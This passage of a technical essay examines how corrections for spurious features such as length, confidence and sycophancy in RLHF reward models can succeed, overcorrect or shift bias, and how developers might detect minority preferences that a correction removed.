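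These are good reasons to limit personalisation, but they don't justify ignoring the low-income students. Telling them about the grant is accurate, harms nobody and inconveniences other students only slightly. As with the refusals on LMArena, developers have to look at what people are asking for and who would be worse off, because the votes don't show this.

Reward-feature models offer one way to do this. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add their own features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. Developers could then keep the weights on those features the same for everyone and let users vary the rest. This would protect a taste for formal answers or an interest in financial aid without letting users turn off accuracy. But someone still has to decide which features get fixed weights, and a group that loses every vote may have little say in that decision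 too.

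## What benchmark scores can show about a debiased reward model

Developers usually test a debiased reward model on a benchmark of fixed answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, splits RewardBench by whether the preferred answer has more or less of a suspect feature, such as length or exclamation marks. Its method raised accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer had less of the feature, and overall accuracy held steady. The paper concludes that the method reduces reliance on style without harming general capability.

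These tests use audit data, but users will read answers from a policy trained on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that audit data alone isn't always enough to distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

### Five outcomes of a correction

Their classification compares two policies trained from the same model with the same β, one on the original reward model and the other on the corrected one. The outcome depends on how the correction changes the average true reward of the policy's answers, and on whether it changes the average level of any spurious feature it doesn't target.

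| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Shift to another bias (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Shift to another bias (harmful) |

A length correction that makes answers more accurate but also more flattering is a success with side effects. The length penalty that made a policy more confident and less accurate caused a harmful shift.

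Only changes in spurious features count as side effects or shifts. The classification generally treats partly genuine features as genuine, so it misses some shifts, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. A loss of thoroughness affects the outcome only if it lowers the average true reward.

Generic priors fit the scheme poorly because they have no target. If an information bottleneck made answers more accurate and less padded, the drop in padding would count as a side effect, because nobody named padding as the feature to remove. Lamparth and colleagues say that they placed several methods without a target in the scheme only loosely.

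### Four starting policies with the same benchmark scores

By the impossibility theorem, four starting policies can have identical audit data but end up with four different outcomes, even when the data include the true reward of every answer.

The proof uses three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and correctness. In the audit data they are uncorrelated and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The true reward is correctness alone, but the reward model has learned

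score = length + confidence + correctness.

The correction removes length from the score and leaves confidence and correctness. On the audit data, this raises the correlation between score and true reward from 0.58 to 0.71. The corrected model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, up from 70%. These figures don't depend on which policy a developer will train.

The features may be correlated differently in the starting policy's answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), which shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Before the correction, average correctness therefore rises by

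(covariance of length and correctness + 1) / β,

if confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. After the correction it rises by only 1/β. The correction therefore changes average correctness by minus the covariance of length and correctness, divided by β. The same reasoning gives the change in confidence. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
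|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful shift |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be more correct, so rewarding length happened to raise correctness. Debiasing removes that benefit. In the first row, longer answers tend to be less correct, so the same debiasing helps.

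Confidence falls in the two middle rows. The definition counts this as a side effect or a shift to another bias because it includes any change in a spurious feature, though those are odd names for a decrease. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by the same amount and the outcomes would stay the same.

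### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but not how often this happens with real language models. The proof uses linear rewards and normally distributed features because these give exact formulas. Lamparth and colleagues also show all the outcomes in a model with a quadratic term, but this is still a simulation with only three features.

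The four cases differ only in their starting policies, and the audit data contain no information about those policies, so the data can't predict the outcomes. A benchmark score therefore can't show that a correction will work for every policy that someone might train with it. A developer who knows the starting policy can better predict the outcome.

If the audit answers come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by e^(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours rare answers. Suppose the starting policy gives one answer once in 10,000 times, and it scores one point higher than all the others. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives that answer 69% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 audit answers would probably not include it.

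Benchmark scores can still be useful predictors of policy quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, with other reward models standing in for the true reward. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, reports that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies.

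Smaller comparisons suggest the same thing. Ivison and colleagues (2024) tested four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average result. A model that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. However, the policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other, and each came from a single run. When Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model extra training, its accuracy changed by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy significantly more useful.

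Benchmark accuracy also does not depend on the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks all answers the same way, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. With β = 0.1, if the better of two answers originally scored 0.2 points higher, the policy would give it 73% of the time instead of 88%.

### Measuring the trained policies

A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by testing the policies trained before and after the correction. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by how these policies' answers differ. The developer needs a list of spurious features and, for each policy's answers, the average true reward and the average level of each feature.

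The true reward is the hardest to get, so developers have to use a substitute, such as factual accuracy or a judge's verdict. The choice of substitute can change the result. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have found no loss. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge whose instructions are independent of the reward used to train the policy. Otherwise, the judge may repeat the reward model's mistakes.

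The list of spurious features will be incomplete, so they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and claiming only that the measured features did not shift. They also recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, and reporting how much the scores vary before and after the correction. Best-of-N sampling or a short training run is enough to produce the answers.

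Real measurements are noisy, so the practical version of the classification leaves out changes within the margin of error. Small studies have wide margins, which makes them more likely to find no side effects. Tracking many features, on the other hand, raises the risk of false alarms. With ten unrelated features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms to catch more real shifts.

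The data used to build the correction can also matter. In a quadratic example from Lamparth and colleagues, the score rises with length among long answers but falls with length among very short ones. A correction fitted to answers of average length subtracts 1 point per unit of length, which lowers the true reward by 0.10. When the same procedure is fitted to answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, where the score falls with length, it adds 1.4 points per unit and the true reward rises by 0.14. The starting policy and the original reward model are the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise building the correction from at least two sets of audit data, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model, and checking whether the outcomes agree.

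### What thirty published works reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to certify a successful correction.

| Evidence about the true reward | Works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 | Length balancing, the calibration of Huang and colleagues, the method of *One Bias After Another* |
| It rose, but the measurements of other features were insufficient | 12 | *ODIN*, the small bias-only expert of Shen, Zheng and colleagues |
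| The work didn't isolate or measure the change in the policy | 13 | The methods of Ng and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues |

Three of the twelve works in the middle row tracked the length of the policy's answers, and one of these also tracked refusals. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence.

Even so, many of the twelve may well describe successful corrections, and most of the works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. Some of the evidence of failure is weak. For two of the five works in the top row, it comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests, in which most of the changes were small. Those tests didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so they can't distinguish overcorrection from a shift to another bias. In another of the five, a length penalty in DPO lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%, but only at one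 setting of β and with a single training run per setting.

Most of the surveyed works correct named biases. The survey doesn't cover *InfoRM* or group-invariant learning. Ng and colleagues provide a theoretical guarantee, but it didn't change the placement of their work. Lamparth and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on an assumed causal structure that preference data can't confirm.

### When a smaller correction helps

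If a correction lowered the true reward, the remedy depends on why. Scaling the correction down generally helps if it was too large, but not if it had the wrong target. Lamparth and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by repeating the correction at several strengths with β fixed. If some partial correction gives a higher true reward than no correction, they conclude that the full correction was too large. Otherwise, they conclude that it removed something valuable.

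Changing the strength of the correction changes how much of a feature's influence it removes, but not which part. More data won't help either if the feature really is valuable.

The earlier example with thoroughness T and padding P shows why this makes sense and where the test can mislead. The full length correction subtracts 0.75(T + P). The table gives the correlation between the corrected score and thoroughness, the only thing people value in the example. If the features are normally distributed, this correlation determines how thorough the answers chosen by best-of-N sampling are.

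| Share of the correction applied | Reward model learned T + 0.5P | Reward model learned 0.5T + P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Every correction makes the reward model that learned 0.5T + P worse, as expected when the target is wrong. Half the correction improves the reward model that learned T + 0.5P, so by this test, the problem is excessive scale. But both corrections target the same partly genuine feature. The smaller correction helps the second model because that model already gave thoroughness more credit than padding.

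The test's result can also depend on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose that, instead of using best-of-N sampling, the developer trains a policy on the model that learned T + 0.5P, with β fixed at 1. The gain in thoroughness falls from 1 without a correction to 0.63 at half strength and 0.25 at full strength, so the test now indicates a wrong target. The half-strength correction improves the ranking but also shrinks the scores, so training pushes less hard towards thoroughness. Restoring the original spread of the scores would raise the gain at half strength to 1.10.

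A purely spurious feature can fail the test too. In the overcorrection from the impossibility proof, length has no value of its own, but every partial correction lowers the true reward because longer answers from that starting policy tend to be more correct. Lamparth and colleagues point out this exception. The test is therefore a good way to find out whether a smaller correction would help a particular policy, but it is less reliable for determining whether the feature had value.

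### A success that harms one user in ten

The classification depends on the average true reward, so it can call a correction successful even if it badly hurts a minority. Suppose a correction makes the policy's answers worth 0.1 points more to 90% of users and 0.5 points less to the other 10%. The average change is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.04.

If no other spurious feature changes, this is a successful correction. It would remain one until the minority lost 0.9 points, nine times what everyone else gains. For a minority of 1%, the limit would be 9.9 points.

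Win rates can hide even larger losses. If all users choose the policy whose answers they value more, the corrected policy wins 90% of comparisons however much the minority loses. If the minority lost 5 points, the average true reward would fall by 0.41, but the win rate would not change.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that tracking averages can miss changes that leave the average the same. They consider this a limited problem because most corrections target biases that affect averages. That is reasonable for a general tendency to write long answers, but not for a minority preference, where the average improves while the minority's experience gets worse.

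Reporting results by group would fix the problem in this example. If we apply the same definitions to each group's own true reward, the correction counts as a success for the 90% and an overcorrection for the 10%. Each group may also need its own list of spurious features. If only the minority cares about formal answers, a change in formality is a side effect for the majority but a real gain or loss for the minority.

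The minority's loss can be easier to detect than the average gain. Suppose each person rates the change once, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Detecting a loss of 0.5 at two standard errors from zero takes 16 people from the minority, while detecting the average gain of 0.04 at the same level takes about 2,500 people. A developer who knows which group is affected can recruit its members directly, even if they are rare.

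Often nobody knows in advance which groups of raters will differ, and obvious categories such as profession may not capture the important differences. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that the consistent differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks. A report that grouped raters by profession would have put all three psychiatrists in the same group.

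Looking for the people who lost the most doesn't solve the problem, because noise alone can produce apparent losses. If everyone actually gained 0.04 points and rated the change once, the lowest tenth of ratings would still average a loss of about 1.7 points. A developer who finds a group this way has to check the group's loss with new ratings.

Asking the same people to judge many answers works better. In the 90 to 10 example, people's true changes have a standard deviation of 0.18, which is hard to detect beside the noise in single ratings. Averaging 25 ratings per person cuts the noise to 0.2, and the averages would then have a standard deviation of 0.27, noticeably more than noise alone would produce. The developer could then see that the correction affects people differently without having to name any groups, but still wouldn't know what the people who lost out had wanted, or whether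 the original reward model had ever learned it.

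## Finding a lost preference in the original data

The original preference data may show what a correction removed. How much a developer can find out depends on whether they kept only the corrected reward model, or also the pooled labels, a record of who made each choice, or people's favourites among three or more answers.

### The corrected model alone

Suppose one reward model scores answers by correctness + 2 × formality, and another by correctness − 2 × formality. Removing formality from either model leaves only correctness. A developer who has only the corrected model can't tell which of the two it came from, because both would give the same scores after correction.

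Removing one direction from a model's activations to correct its scores loses information in the same way. Adding any multiple of that direction to the original scoring weights changes the original scores but not the corrected ones.

A developer can sometimes undo a correction if they kept a record of it. If they recorded that they subtracted 4 points per hundred tokens, they can add the points back. If they used a small bias-only expert, they can keep it and add its output to the main expert's. An information bottleneck leaves nothing comparable to add back.

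The corrected model's inner layers may still represent formality even if its score doesn't depend on it. That representation would show only that the model can recognise formal answers. To find out whether anyone liked them, the developer needs data on people's choices.

### Testing what the corrected score misses

With pooled labels, a developer can run a residual test on pairs that weren't in the training data:

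1. Use the corrected model's scores to predict which answer people chose.
2. Add a candidate feature, such as formality, and check whether the predictions improve.
3. Repeat both steps with the original reward model's scores.

The second step fits

log-odds that people chose A = a × (difference in score) + b × (difference in feature).

If b is clearly different from zero with the corrected scores but not with the original ones, the correction removed something that predicted people's choices. If b is just as large with the original scores, the original model had never learned it.

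The test doesn't show whether the correction removed a value or a bias. In the earlier example with thoroughness T and padding P, suppose people's choices follow T + 0.5P. Subtracting the effect of length leaves a score of 0.25T − 0.25P, and the best fit has a = 1 and b = 0.75 for length. If choices follow 0.5T + P instead, the corrected score is −0.25T + 0.25P, and the best fit again has a = 1 and b = 0.75. The residual is the same whether people preferred longer answers mostly for their thoroughness or mostly for their padding. To tell which, the developer has to ask people to compare answers that differ only in thoroughness or only in padding.

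The developer also has to think of the right feature to test. Movva and colleagues' method for finding measurable preferences could supply candidates, but testing many of them raises the risk of false positives. With 32 features, a threshold strict enough to offset that risk roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose 10% of users always choose the answer with a certain feature, and the rest don't care and choose at random. The feature then wins 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about

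(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin flip, and the 0.05 is the feature's lead over an even split. If only 2% of users care about the feature instead of 10%, it wins 51% of the time and the developer needs 25 times as much data, or about 19,600 comparisons, which is roughly as many as there are in all of WebGPT.

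These figures are optimistic because they assume that the users who care about the feature never choose the answer without it. If the feature is worth one point of reward to these users and they follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the answer that has it only 73% of the time. Detecting the 10% group then takes about 3,700 comparisons.

The figures also include only pairs whose answers differ in the feature. If only one in a hundred pairs differs this way, the developer needs a hundred times as many pairs, or 78,000 for the 10% group and almost two million for the 2% group.

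Even unlimited pooled data won't reveal some preferences. If 10% of users like formal answers and another 10% dislike them just as strongly, formal answers win half the time and the pooled data show no residual preference about formality.

### A divided population or random choices

As in the grant example, anonymous labels look the same whether 80% of people always prefer answer A to answer B or each person chooses at random, with an 80% chance of picking A. Either way, each label has an 80% chance of favouring A, so collecting more anonymous labels can't distinguish the two cases.

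Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this and add another possibility, that some people have no preference but the survey makes them choose. They also show what extra data would distinguish the cases:

| Population | A wins | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
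| 80% always choose A, 20% always choose B | 80% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time at random | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% have no preference | 80% | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues measure stable disagreement as the variance in people's individual tendencies, and prove that it is twice the gap between the third and fourth columns. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like firm preferences.

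We can learn more from pooled labels if we know how people choose. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study populations with two types of user, each following the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They prove that pooled comparisons of at least five answers almost always determine both types' scores and the share of users in each. Four answers aren't enough because they give only six win rates for seven unknowns, whereas five give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

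The exceptions include two equally large types with exactly opposite preferences. The result also requires exact win rates for all ten pairs, but a prompt with only two answers provides just one win rate. The result shows that pooled data can sometimes reveal a divided population, but it probably doesn't offer a practical way to find a small minority in existing preference data.

Response times could help find a lost preference without identifying anyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If the students in the Pell Grant example followed this model, those who preferred the grant answer by ten points would decide four to five times as fast as those who preferred the alternative by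 one point.

Echenique and colleagues prove that giving fast choices more weight recovers the average preference, even from a single anonymous choice per person. In the example, this weighting would show that the grant answer has the higher average value. But the method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and its real-world test used choices between payments at different times. Reading two long answers takes much longer than comparing two payments, and differences in reading speed could hide the signal in response times. Standard preference datasets also don't record response times.

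### Estimating how much people disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* tries to detect hidden context from pooled labels. Its reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context. The chance that people prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits the means and spreads to people's choices. A contested answer sometimes beats much better answers and sometimes loses to much worse ones, so its win rates stay closer to 50% than those of an uncontested answer with the same mean. A second version of the method replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed list of scores.

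The paper measures the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²).

An r² near 1 means the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in their value, while a lower r² means hidden context matters more.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of Anthropic conversations. Annotators judged about half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward model was not given the instruction that applied to each pair.

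| Training data | r² with means and spreads | r² with a list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two halves lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected a hidden difference without any record of it. But this was an easy case, with two large groups of labels that often conflicted. A preference held by 2% of users would change r² much less. The measure also doesn't show what the disagreement is about, and it counts random choices as hidden context, so it can't solve the problem of the 80 to 20 split.

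The method also treats the values of the two answers as independent, although the same person judges both. In the grant example, the students who value the grant answer most are the ones who value the alternative least.

### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Comparisons alone don't fully determine these means and spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that every predicted choice stays the same if you add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number. A spread of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer can't tell whether people disagree more about an answer by comparing its spread in two separately trained reward models. The r² measure avoids this particular problem because neither change affects it.

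Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels to individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer that clears them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2. Comparing the two answers directly would produce an even split and reveal neither spread.

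Anchor labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 82.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset of split votes. Fang and colleagues created the labels in these tests by having another reward model or a language model score each answer, then applying two cut-offs to the scores. Because the labels didn't come from users, some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. The estimated spread may also partly reflect how hard that judge's scores are to predict, rather than how much users disagree. Anchor labels from many different users would be better evidence of a lost preference.

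Both papers also use the spread to avoid risky answers, ranking each answer by a low point in its distribution instead of its mean. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, one reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 32.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Ranking by the low point reduced this to 13.4%, and the model's accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

This kind of caution can harm a minority preference. The grant answer has a mean value of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the alternative has 0.8 and 0.4. If we treat both distributions as normal and rank the answers by their tenth percentile, the grant answer scores −3.1 and the alternative 0.3. The developer would reject the answer with the higher mean because people disagree about it, even with perfect estimates of the means and spreads. *Distributional Preference Learning* also recommends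 reading the answers with large spreads, which is a better way to find a lost preference.

### Knowing who made each choice

A developer who knows who made each choice needs far fewer comparisons. Suppose again that a few users always choose the answer with the feature and everyone else chooses at random. The developer can group the labels by person and look for people who chose the same way every time. Over ten comparisons, only about one in 500 people choosing at random would do this.

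| What the developer knows | 10% of users care | 2% of users care | 10% care, but only 1% of pairs differ in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pooled labels | 780 | 19,600 | 78,000 |
| Who made each choice | 160 (16 people, 10 each) | 960 (80 people, 12 each) | 16,000 |
| Who belongs to the group | 6 | 6 | 600 |

Each number of comparisons in the table gives at least about an 80% chance of detecting the preference and at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The bottom row includes only comparisons by members of the group. Six comparisons are enough there because six random choices would all go the same way only 3% of the time.

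Real users are less consistent. If members choose the feature 73% of the time, the number of comparisons in the bottom row rises from 6 to about 35, still far below the 3,700 pooled comparisons needed for a group of 10%. Grouping labels by person can also reveal opposite tastes that cancel out in the pooled data.

Finding a preference about a rare feature still takes many judgments. If only 1% of pairs differ in the feature, each of the 16 people would have to judge about 1,000 pairs. A developer who already suspects a particular feature can avoid this by collecting new pairs that all differ in it.

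With enough varied comparisons from one person, a developer can estimate how much that person values each feature. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Collecting that many from each person is impractical for a detailed reward model unless the model first learns a small set of features from everyone's choices, as reward-feature models do.

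Annotators can each choose consistently and still disagree for reasons other than taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who variously take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. They may disagree only because they understood the question differently. The remedy is to write clearer instructions, not to train a separate reward model for each group.

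Inconsistent annotators can skew a dataset as well as add noise to it. In tests on two datasets, removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If their mistakes had been random and balanced, removing these annotators should have changed the averages much less. But consistency checks can also remove people who are still making up their minds about a difficult question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving these partly consistent answers less weight instead of discarding them all.

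### Choosing a favourite among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one choice between two responses, the data can't identify the mix of preferences, even with infinitely many users. In their counterexample, opposite tastes cancel out, as they did with formality, so users split evenly on every comparison whether their tastes are strong, weak or absent.

Suppose each person now chooses a favourite from three answers with formality −1, 0 and 1. If half the users give formality a weight of 2 and the other half −2, the two extreme answers each get 44% of the votes and the middle one gets 12%. If nobody cares about formality, each answer gets a third. We can therefore detect the division from one choice per person, without recording who made each choice.

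Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics, which Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It shows that choices among three or more answers determine the full distribution of users' weights under these assumptions:

- Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several answers.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this condition.
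- The features vary over a continuous range that includes zero for every answer.
- The prompts and answers that users see don't depend on their weights.
- There are infinitely many users.

The fourth assumption can easily fail when users write their own prompts. Low-income students, for example, may be more likely to ask about money. Developers can satisfy the assumption by assigning prompts at random, but then they may collect fewer opinions from the people who need the answers. Even when all the assumptions hold, developers can use the theorem to work out how many users have each set of weights, but not which users they are.

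The researchers also tested whether the third option helps. They simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases that might describe them. The training method estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type, trains a separate policy for each type using those probabilities as weights, then repeats both steps. The table shows how often the best policy for each type preferred the phrase that users of that type had chosen.

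| Training | Type 1 (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Types inferred from three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred from two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Adding a third option helped both of the opposite types, which a single policy had served barely better than chance. But accuracy was still far below what was possible with known types, and it fell slightly for the largest type. Choosing from three options also provides more information per user than choosing from two, which may explain part of the gain.

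The theorem requires the features to be known, so a developer looking for a lost preference needs to take them from the original model or from the answers themselves. If the developer uses the corrected reward model's internal representation instead, and the correction removed formality from it, the estimated weights can't show that anyone cared about formality, however many options people chose from.
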